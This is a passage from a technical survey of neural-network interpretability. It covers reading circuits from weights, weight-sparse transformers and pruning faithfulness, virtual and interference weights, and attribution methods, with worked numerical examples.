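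They then wrote a new network that followed this description, without copying the learned weights. According to Olah's talk, the new network covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. They measured how strongly the artificial and natural detectors responded to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations. The artificial detectors approximated the natural ones across the range, but coped less well with varied colours and textures, which the natural detectors handle.

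This is much better evidence than a persuasive diagram. It shows that the algorithm, as people had understood it, is enough to produce curve detectors with similar responses. It does not show that the natural units do nothing else. The test images were all curves, so the test could not show whether another kind of image also makes the natural units fire, and the copy left out the small weights whose role nobody knew. Olah and colleagues allow for this possibility, but argue from all the evidence on curve detectors, including photographs and rotated images, that any other cause must be rare or weak.

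Deleting part of a circuit instead tests whether the network depends on that part. InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways for animal heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They inhibit each other over several layers before feeding units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as one would expect from the weights.

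### Describing language-model features from weights

Reading weights in a language model is harder, partly because of the transformer's attention layers. A transformer has two main kinds of layer. *MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons) contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. *Attention layers* move information from earlier tokens to later ones, in amounts that depend on the text. A feature's response to a word can therefore depend on words far away, and a table of fixed weights does not record that dependence.

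The neurons of MLP layers are also often polysemantic, so researchers may replace them with a *transcoder*, a wider and sparsely active substitute trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. If an earlier feature has activation f and writes the direction d, and a later feature reads the direction e, then the earlier one contributes approximately

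f × (d · e)

to the later one, ignoring what the layers in between do to the signal. Here d · e is the sum of the products of matching entries in d and e. It measures how far the two directions agree and does not change with the input, so it plays the part of a weight between the two features, even when several layers separate them.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these fixed numbers to label features without a dataset or another language model. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers from first to last:

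1. For each feature, it compares the direction the feature reads with the embedding of every token, which is the vector that the token starts with. Tokens whose match is far above the average, by at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations depending on the model, become candidate triggers.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, using a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens already assigned to them.
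3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only the tokens that really activate the feature.

Because of the last step, the labels do not come purely from weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues included it because a connection that is strong in the weights does not always matter when the model is running. The thresholds reflect the assumption that only exceptionally strong connections are meaningful. Drawing only the largest weights in an image model relies on the same assumption.

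The WeightLens evaluation covered about 250 features per layer, with a language model judging the descriptions. WeightLens matched or beat methods based on a feature's strongest activations when the judge used a description to write new text that should activate the feature. It did worse when the test was whether the feature fired only on inputs that fitted the description. A feature labelled with a few trigger words may also fire in context-dependent situations that the weights did not reveal.

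The method also produces no validated description for many features. It found one for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, it did worst in the middle layers. A feature in layer 12 of Gemma, which fires on things that the text has already mentioned or that words such as "this" or "the former" point back to, illustrates why. No list of tokens could describe it, because any noun might refer to something already mentioned. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the pattern by tracing, in particular texts, which earlier words had influenced the feature through attention.

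Descriptions based on activations also tended to be poor for the features that WeightLens could not label. Some of the apparent weakness of weights may therefore be due to these features being hard to describe.

### Training a model to have fewer weights

In 2021, Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few nonzero weights would eliminate the long tail, but they thought it speculative whether the findings would carry over to ordinary networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow.

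The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that could still do the task. Pruning removes a unit by freezing it at its average activation, and the search optimizes for both task performance and small circuit size. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else in place, performance on its task fell sharply.

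One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads or writes. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. An attention layer then uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model produces.

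The researchers used the circuit for closing lists to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list only once. Both mistakes occurred, and the second occurred in the full model as well as in the pruned circuit. Someone who looked only at which inputs activated each unit could easily have missed them.

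When announcing the work, Leo Gao (2025) described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that they do not have to be found again for each input. But they do depend on the task, because pruning needs examples of it. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections to check, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without any examples. They do not think this is likely for the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections, with another 1,217 belonging to parts they left out of their description.

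Sparse models have readable weights, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and use than dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and also improves predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

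They therefore also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with *bridges* that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed a signal for double quotation marks into one for single marks, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that at least some findings from a sparse model apply to a dense one.

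### Small circuits that the model does not use

Pruning searches for a small circuit that gives the right answers, which may differ from the circuit that the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories and tested whether the two circuits match. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, although on one of his three tasks only some of them did, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he found several signs that they misrepresented the models.

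Drori also tested pruning on a nonsense task. In the sensible version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and continues with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95 per cent of the answers right. The sensible task needed about 10 nodes, so circuit size does distinguish the two tasks to some extent, but the result shows that pruning can find circuits that were not in the original model.

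Activations also differed between the full model and the pruned circuit. In the full model, one attention head attended mostly to the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and it worked only because the remaining units were barely active on words other than names. Another unit separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model, so a label based on the circuit diagram would have been wrong for the full model.

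Drori also tested whether circuits made the same predictions as the model on sentences slightly different from those used for pruning. The model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person, here "him". All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by identifying the first person's gender, or by identifying the second person's and choosing the opposite. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, one of the full models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that did well on the original examples. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to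 zero on the same-gender sentences.

A commenter on the post suggests that this can happen because many units in a large network have effects that cancel out, and a search that can remove any of them can choose a combination whose removal happens to push the output towards the right answer. Drori identifies another cause. Transformers rescale the residual stream just before producing an output, and pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. A few units that had contributed only slightly to the right answer can then appear to be enough. When he held the scale at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance. These circuits matched one model better on the new sentences but another model worse, so fixing the scale did not fully solve the problem.

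These results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori states that they are only weak evidence about whether training sparse models is worthwhile. His version was also harsher than OpenAI's, because he set removed units to zero instead of to their average. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. Gao and colleagues say that their test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Their bracket circuit has better support than most, because they used it to predict a mistake that the full model then made. Drori leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense ones if the pruning method also had to preserve what each unit does.

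## Weights between units that are not directly connected

A network's weights record only the connections between neighbouring layers. A curve detector depends on the pixels of the image, but several layers lie in between, so no single stored weight gives the strength of that connection. Voss and colleagues listed this as the second of the three barriers. They calculate the missing number from the weights along the way and call it an *expanded weight*. Researchers who study language models usually call it a *virtual weight*.

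### Multiplying along the routes

Suppose that a source feeds two units in a middle layer, with weights of 2 and 1, and that these feed a target with weights of 0.5 and −3. One route from source to target has a strength of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the other has a strength of 1 × (−3) = −3. The virtual weight is their sum, −2. For whole layers, the calculation is a product of matrices:

V = W₂W₁

W₁ holds the weights into the middle layer, and W₂ holds the weights out of it. Each entry of V describes the connection from one source unit to one target unit. It is the sum, over every unit in the middle layer, of the weight from the source to that unit times the weight from that unit to the target.

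Without nonlinearities, this number would be exact, and raising the source by 1 would lower the target by 2 on every input. With a ReLU in the middle layer, it holds only while both middle units are active. If the second is inactive, its path contributes nothing, so a small increase in the source raises the target.

Voss and colleagues generally get their virtual weights from gradients. They ignore each nonlinear operation or replace it with the closest linear one, then calculate how fast the target changes as the source changes. Because every remaining operation is linear, this rate is the same for every input and equals the matrix product. The researcher also doesn't need to know how the program stores its weights, which helps with an unfamiliar model.

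Multiplying the weights can reveal a pattern that a single layer's weights obscure. One unit in InceptionV1 detects black and white at the centre of its window, and its strongest inputs are several units that distinguish black and white from colour. The virtual weights from one layer further back show that these inputs together check that colour is absent from the centre. The earlier grids of weights used the same calculation to skip a bottleneck. Over longer distances, the weights tend to form smooth shapes like drawings of electron orbitals, and nobody was sure how to interpret them.

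### Routes that cancel

Virtual weights can fail badly even in a tiny network. Take one with a single input x, two hidden units and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. If x is 3, the two terms are 3 and 0, and if x is −3, they are 0 and 3, so y is 3 in both cases. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both weights out of them are 1, so the virtual weight from x to y is 1 − 1 = 0. It is still zero if ReLU is replaced with a different straight line, such as half of its input. A diagram of virtual weights would therefore show no connection between x and y, although y depends only on x.

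Voss and colleagues found the same failure in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, such as unit mixed3b 345. This unit receives input from high-low frequency detectors facing both ways, so it responds whether the fine detail is on the left of an edge or on the right. At any given place, a unit two layers back that detects fine detail excites one set of these detectors and inhibits the other. These two effects cancel in the virtual weights, so the boundary detector appears to ignore fine detail, even though fine detail can strongly excite or inhibit it depending on the rest of the image.

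They suggest three remedies: searching for the largest gradient that any input produces between the two units, taking the gradient on one particular example, or collecting gradients over many examples and sorting them into a few typical cases. For the absolute-value network, the largest gradient is 1, the gradient at x = −3 is −1, and the collected gradients would separate into those two cases. All three remedies reveal the connection, but they depend on inputs, and the original calculation was appealing because it didn't.

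### Writing to and reading from the residual stream

Virtual weights are better justified in a transformer's residual stream. A feature in layer 3 adds its output to the stream, and a feature in layer 9 reads the stream directly, so this path between them contains no ReLU. Its virtual weight is the number d · e from the previous section, where d is the direction the earlier feature writes and e is the direction the later one reads.

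*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this number to separate the part of a connection that varies with the input from the part that doesn't. Earlier methods traced features through an MLP layer with gradients, which depend on which of the layer's neurons are active. A researcher might find that a "Polish surname" feature activates a later feature on one text, but still not know whether English surnames would activate it on another. When a transcoder replaces the MLP layer, d · e gives the strength of each direct connection, which is the same for every text.

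Dunefsky and colleagues use the term *de-embedding* when the source is a token's starting vector. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest scores, calculated from the weights alone, were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature therefore probably responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Only some routes in a transformer have a fixed strength. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) distinguishes the direct route through the residual stream from routes through attention or other features. Routes through attention vary in strength with the text, and routes through other features depend on whether those features are active. A table of d · e values covers only the direct route.

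### Features that share dimensions

The direct route has a different problem, which arises even if researchers have identified every feature correctly. Consider a network that has to squeeze three features into two dimensions and then return each one at its original value. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of superposition. If W is the matrix that compresses the features and its transpose Wᵀ reads them back, the virtual weights from inputs to outputs are U = WᵀW:

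| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The task requires 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, so the six values of −0.5 don't correspond to anything in it. The network cannot remove them all while keeping every diagonal value at 1, because a product of matrices that passes through two dimensions cannot equal the three-by-three identity matrix.

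A ReLU at the output makes the extra weights harmless much of the time. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present with a value of 1, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network returns only half of each value.

The nonlinearity can greatly reduce interference between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A table of virtual weights describes only the linear part of the computation, so it shows the interference but not the effect of the ReLU, which removes most of it.

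Researchers call a connection like these −0.5s an *interference weight*. It exists because features share dimensions, and it either doesn't help the model do its task or makes the model worse at it. Not every weight caused by shared dimensions is an interference weight, because some overlap is useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines features that tend to occur together. If whiskers and paws often appear in the same photograph, a positive weight between them can improve the network's estimate of both.

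### Two definitions of interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a larger version of the three-feature network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature present about 2 per cent of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used networks of this form to study how features are arranged. The later paper treats the network as a very simple circuit that copies each input to its own output through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. The task requires only 100 of the network's 10,000 virtual weights.

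The network was trained twice from different random starting points. The weights that the task needs were clearly positive both times, but the other weights in one network were unrelated to the same weights in the other. This is expected if interference depends on which features happened to end up close together.

They offer two definitions of an interference weight. The first splits each virtual weight into an ideal weight and a remainder, and the remainder is the interference. The ideal weight is roughly the value that training would choose if it could set every virtual weight separately, without the narrow layer. The second definition uses the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces:

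ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = loss without the weight − loss with it

If removing the weight does not raise the loss, the whole weight counts as interference.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a weight would ideally be 0.6 but is actually 0.4. Under the first definition, it contains −0.2 of interference. Under the second, it is useful, because removing it would raise the loss.

The first definition also assumes that there is a separate ideal weight to recover, which may not always be true. For example, a network might need to double each of two features that never occur together. It can store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number in the same dimension, then double both with a single weight of 2. Adding up the weights each feature needs would give 4 instead. Olah and colleagues therefore doubt that shared weights are always sums of simpler ones, an assumption behind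 some methods that split a network's parameters into components.

In the 100-feature network, one could largely separate useful weights from interference by size. Real models are harder, because some interference weights are as large as useful ones. Olah and colleagues reproduced this with a second network that had to approximate

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where x holds 128 features, A is a matrix with few nonzero entries, and every entry of v is −0.1. The network had only 16 dimensions in which to do it. About 200 of the 16,384 entries of A are nonzero, and in the trained network the corresponding virtual weights overlap in size with the interference. The researchers present all this as preliminary work and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

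### Every virtual weight in a tiny language model

Results from toy networks don't settle whether interference weights matter in a model trained on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for them in a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and about 2.9 million parameters. Unlike most transformers, it never rescales the residual stream, so its direct virtual weights are exact.

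The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's errors back at the output so the model's predictions stayed the same. They then wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, text positions, features and *logits*. A logit is the score the model gives a candidate for the next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
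|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Direct | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21 million |
| Features | Logits | Direct | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Setting how much attention one pays another | 105 million |

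There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They add no degrees of freedom, because they are all products of the same small matrices. Training therefore cannot adjust one virtual weight without changing many others.

For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner, Wu and Batson used two measures to find out whether such a weight matters.

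*Effectiveness* measures how much a weight changes the model's output, for better or worse. It estimates the average distance between the predicted probabilities with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to a logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A large weight can score very low if its token is never a plausible continuation. Suppose that s is always 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.000045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, nearly 1,800 times as much.

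*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, the same test as in the second definition of interference. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, in units called nats. For a weight that leads to a logit, the change in loss at one place in the text is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, with the last term included only if the target token is the correct one

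If the weight is positive and its source is active, the first term is negative, because removing the weight lowers the probability of its target and raises that of every other token. The second term is a penalty for removing the weight, and it applies only when the target is the correct token. Since "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", its positive weight can only make predictions worse.

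The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm because the rest of the model already makes "utions" very unlikely. It is about one thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting those weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, with plausible upper-case continuations at the top of the list. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so this example doesn't depend on the transcoder having found the right features.

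A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and the opening bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens, and these are harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script ones down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

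A third feature fires on line breaks in computer code. It gets its signal from earlier code through attention, while negative direct weights stop it from firing on other kinds of blank space. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which misleadingly suggests that it depends on where a token is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, so together they add little more than a constant. The absolute-value network had the opposite problem, because cancellation there made a strong connection look like nothing.

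### How many weights the model can lose

If most virtual weights are interference, researchers should be able to delete them and interpret the rest. Turner, Wu and Batson removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss on that text is 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
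| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.01 nats in loss means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 1 per cent. Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results overall, so effectiveness is a better guide than size to which weights the model can do without. Performance was poor with 99 per cent of the virtual weights removed, which leaves roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

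The model's most effective weights were helpful. Within each of the six groups in the earlier table, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. Training evidently gets the most important connections right and leaves many small errors elsewhere.

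The results are less encouraging for reading the whole model. Removing 85 per cent of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, even though the language model has only one layer. Nearly half of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, although many of the effects were tiny. About 2.4 per cent of the weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total help, but that estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing many at once could have a different effect.

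Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better way of ranking these weights would not make the model sparse, because they think the obstacle is the choice of units. The model may treat tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech. If so, a few connections between groups could replace very many connections between individual tokens.

### Using activations to filter weights

These measurements are impractical in large models. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs, and even in the tiny model the researchers calculated helpfulness for only a sample of each kind of weight. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier studied an 18-layer language model with a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of that feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

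Researchers checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Olah and colleagues similarly found that, in a toy network with two sets of features that never occurred together, the weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them. This makes sense because overlap between features does no harm if they are never active together.

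Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted each virtual weight by how often, and how strongly, its source is active while its target is active. They call the result *expected residual attribution* (ERA):

ERA = V × average of (source activation if the target is active, otherwise 0)

Suppose two features have a virtual weight of 0.8 but are never active together. Their ERA is zero. Another pair has a virtual weight of only 0.1, but both features are active on one token in five, and the source's activation on those tokens is 2. The average over all tokens is then 0.4 and the ERA is 0.04, so this pair ranks above the first despite its smaller weight.

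A variant called target-weighted ERA gives more importance to moments when the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. Re-sorting the game feature's connections by it removed many unrelated concepts and kept the connections to another game-naming feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee.

Both versions handle inhibition poorly. In the neuron from the first section, the second source has a weight of −2 and turns the neuron off when the source's activation is 1. ERA counts only moments when the target is on, so a source that always turned it off would score zero, the same as a source with no influence. For weights that lead to features, Turner, Wu and Batson instead calculate what the target's activation would be without the weight. With the second source at 1, the neuron's activation is 0. Without that weight it would be 0.6, so their method attributes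 a reduction of 0.6 to the weight.

Target-weighted ERA can also rank an extremely small virtual weight highly if its two features are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the method not only removes large interference weights but also substantially changes which connections look important. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that its scores depend on the dataset used to calculate them, which makes it less reliable as a purely weight-based method. The labels of BERT's neurons also depended on the dataset.

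An outside test in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better filters exist. The paper rebuilds the network of 128 features in 16 dimensions, but keeps its compressing matrix fixed during training. It then trains a ranking of the virtual weights by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top-ranked ones, suppressing the rest and adjusting the ranking to reduce the error. This ranking found the useful weights far better than either version of ERA.

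Arora and colleagues also question removing one weight at a time, because weights can interact. If each of two connections can compensate for the loss of the other, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both does damage. When they kept only the top-ranked weights, the network's loss fell below that of the complete network, so some of the deleted weights had been raising the loss. They trained their ranking on the same kind of deletion they used to test it, which gave it an advantage. The network is also tiny, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on trillions of connections.

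All these filters change what a picture of weights means. In Voss and colleagues' scheme, weights alone show how a network computes one layer from another. ERA multiplies a weight by activations and averages over many inputs, so the picture also depends on the choice of text. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the question by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5. But they also needed activations to select the features. The same difficulty led the group to concentrate on attribution graphs, which describe one prompt at a time.

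### Real connections without a function

Each large virtual weight describes a real part of the model's forward pass, so Turner, Wu and Batson do not regard these weights as inherently misleading. If "IN" is the current token, the calculation adds a large amount to the score for "utions". It would be a mistake, though, to infer that the model has learned to use this connection for something.

Whether researchers can ignore such connections depends on what they are studying. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Researchers investigating those failures would need to include interference weights in their analysis. For studying a model's alignment, Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less than the others, but they are not fully convinced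 and want other researchers to scrutinise the claim.

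## Attributions: why a unit fired on this input

Virtual weights need filtering because a strong connection may carry no signal on a particular input. An attribution instead starts from the input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as finding scores R₁, …, R_N for the parts of an input x₁, …, x_N, given one chosen output unit. A positive score means that the part raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered it. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate the scores.

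### What the word covers

Researchers use "attribution" for at least three tasks. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by what receives the credit: parts of the input, internal components of the network, or training examples. Attribution to training examples is about how the output would differ if the network had never seen a certain example. In its simplest form, it requires retraining the network without that example, so it concerns where the weights came from, and the rest of this section does not cover it.

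For an image classifier, attribution to the input usually produces a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the result. For a language model, it gives each token of the prompt a score. Bau Lab's *Week 7* suggests using these scores to find out why the model generated a specific word. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* prefers attribution to internal components over attribution to pixels. A single pixel means little without its neighbours, and its value changes with the brightness of the photograph, whereas attribution to a hidden layer lets us ask whether a floppy ear mattered.

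The term "attribution graph" also has more than one meaning. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) used it for diagrams of how features in InceptionV1 lead to a class. For example, the class "tench", a kind of fish, depends on a feature for hands holding fish, which depends on features for scales, people and fish. Each diagram summarises a class of images, while the attribution graphs that researchers now draw for language models each describe one prompt.

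### The exact case

Attribution is simplest between adjacent layers, when the target is z, the unit's total before the nonlinearity. Rearranging the formula for z gives

z − b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

so the direct contributions account for everything except the bias. In the worked neuron from the first section, they add up to 1.1. Setting any source to zero lowers z by that source's contribution, whatever the other sources are doing.

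Olah and his colleagues considered attribution between adjacent layers to be "on firm grounding" for this reason. Ancona and colleagues prove the related result that all the rules they compare give the same scores when a model is linear, although somebody still has to choose the baseline.

### What one ReLU changes

Now let the target be the neuron's output after ReLU, which is also 0.6. If all three sources were at zero, z would be −0.5 and the output would be 0. Together the sources raised the output by 0.6, but their direct contributions add up to 1.1. The other 0.5 offset the negative bias, and this amount can be divided between the first and third sources in more than one way.

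Four common rules illustrate the choice. In each formula, y is the output, and the baseline for every source is zero.

*Gradient times activation* is the rule from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*:

aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

Here ∂y/∂aᵢ is the gradient. The neuron is firing, so the scores equal the direct contributions, which are 0.6 for the first source and 0.5 for the third.

*Single ablation* sets one source to zero and records how far the output falls:

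y(a) − y(a with aᵢ = 0)

Removing the first source lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, and removing the third lowers it to 0.1, so they score 0.6 and 0.5. These scores match those from gradient times activation only because neither removal pushes z below zero. With a bias of −0.7, the output would be 0.4 and removing either source would reduce it to 0, so both would score 0.4, while gradient times activation would still give 0.6 and 0.5.

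*Integrated gradients* moves all the sources together from their baseline values, ā, to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

(aᵢ − āᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at ā + t(a − ā)

Here t is the fraction of the path completed, and z = 1.1t − 0.5. The neuron is off, and every gradient is zero, until t reaches 0.5/1.1 ≈ 0.455. For the remaining 0.545 of the path, each source's gradient equals its weight. The first source therefore scores 0.545 × 0.6 ≈ 0.33, and the third scores 0.545 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27.

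The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, adds the sources one at a time and averages over every possible order:

average over orders of [y(earlier sources and i) − y(earlier sources)]

Sources not yet added stay at zero. The second source is at zero anyway, so only the order of the other two matters. If the first source is added before the third, the output rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.6, so the first source gets credit for 0.1 and the third for 0.5. In the opposite order, the third source gets no credit because z only reaches 0, and the first gets credit for 0.6. The average over the two orders is 0.35 for the first source and 0.25 for the third.

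| Rule | First source | Second source | Third source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Single ablation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Many other attribution methods are closely related to these. Ancona and colleagues show that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, is identical to gradient times input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with its average slope between the baseline and the actual value. Its results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, and for the worked neuron they are the same, because both use an average slope of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545.

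### The question behind each rule

A gradient on its own describes the effect of a small change. Ancona and colleagues use the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow in ten years to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar should go into the second, which returns nearly ten times as much. But if the original investments were $100,000 and $1,000, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives that investment's contribution to the total. In a network, this method is exact only if the gradient stays the same between the input and the baseline.

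Single ablation measures how much the output would fall if one source were removed and the rest stayed. These drops do not have to add up to the output. In the worked neuron, 0.5 of the output requires both the first and third sources, so ablation counts that 0.5 twice, once for each source.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give scores that always add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. They follow different standards of fairness, so they divide the 0.5 that requires both sources differently. The Shapley value gives each source half of it, and the first source also keeps the 0.1 that it can produce alone. Integrated gradients divides the whole 0.6 in proportion to the direct contributions, 6 to 5.

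The rules also differ greatly in how much computation they need. One backward pass, which runs the calculation from output to input, gives the gradients for every source. Ablation takes one forward pass per source. An exact Shapley value requires the output for every combination of sources, which is more than a million for 20 sources, so researchers use approximations.

Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with removing one pixel at a time (ablation), using a network that recognises handwritten digits and an image of a zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but ablation did not. They then set pixels to zero one after another, starting with the ones each method scored highest. The pixels chosen by ablation reduced the network's score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by integrated gradients had the larger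 effect. Ablation had identified pixels that mattered individually, while integrated gradients had identified pixels that mattered as a group. The size of the removed area also affects the map produced by covering parts of a photograph with grey squares. In one example, the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large.

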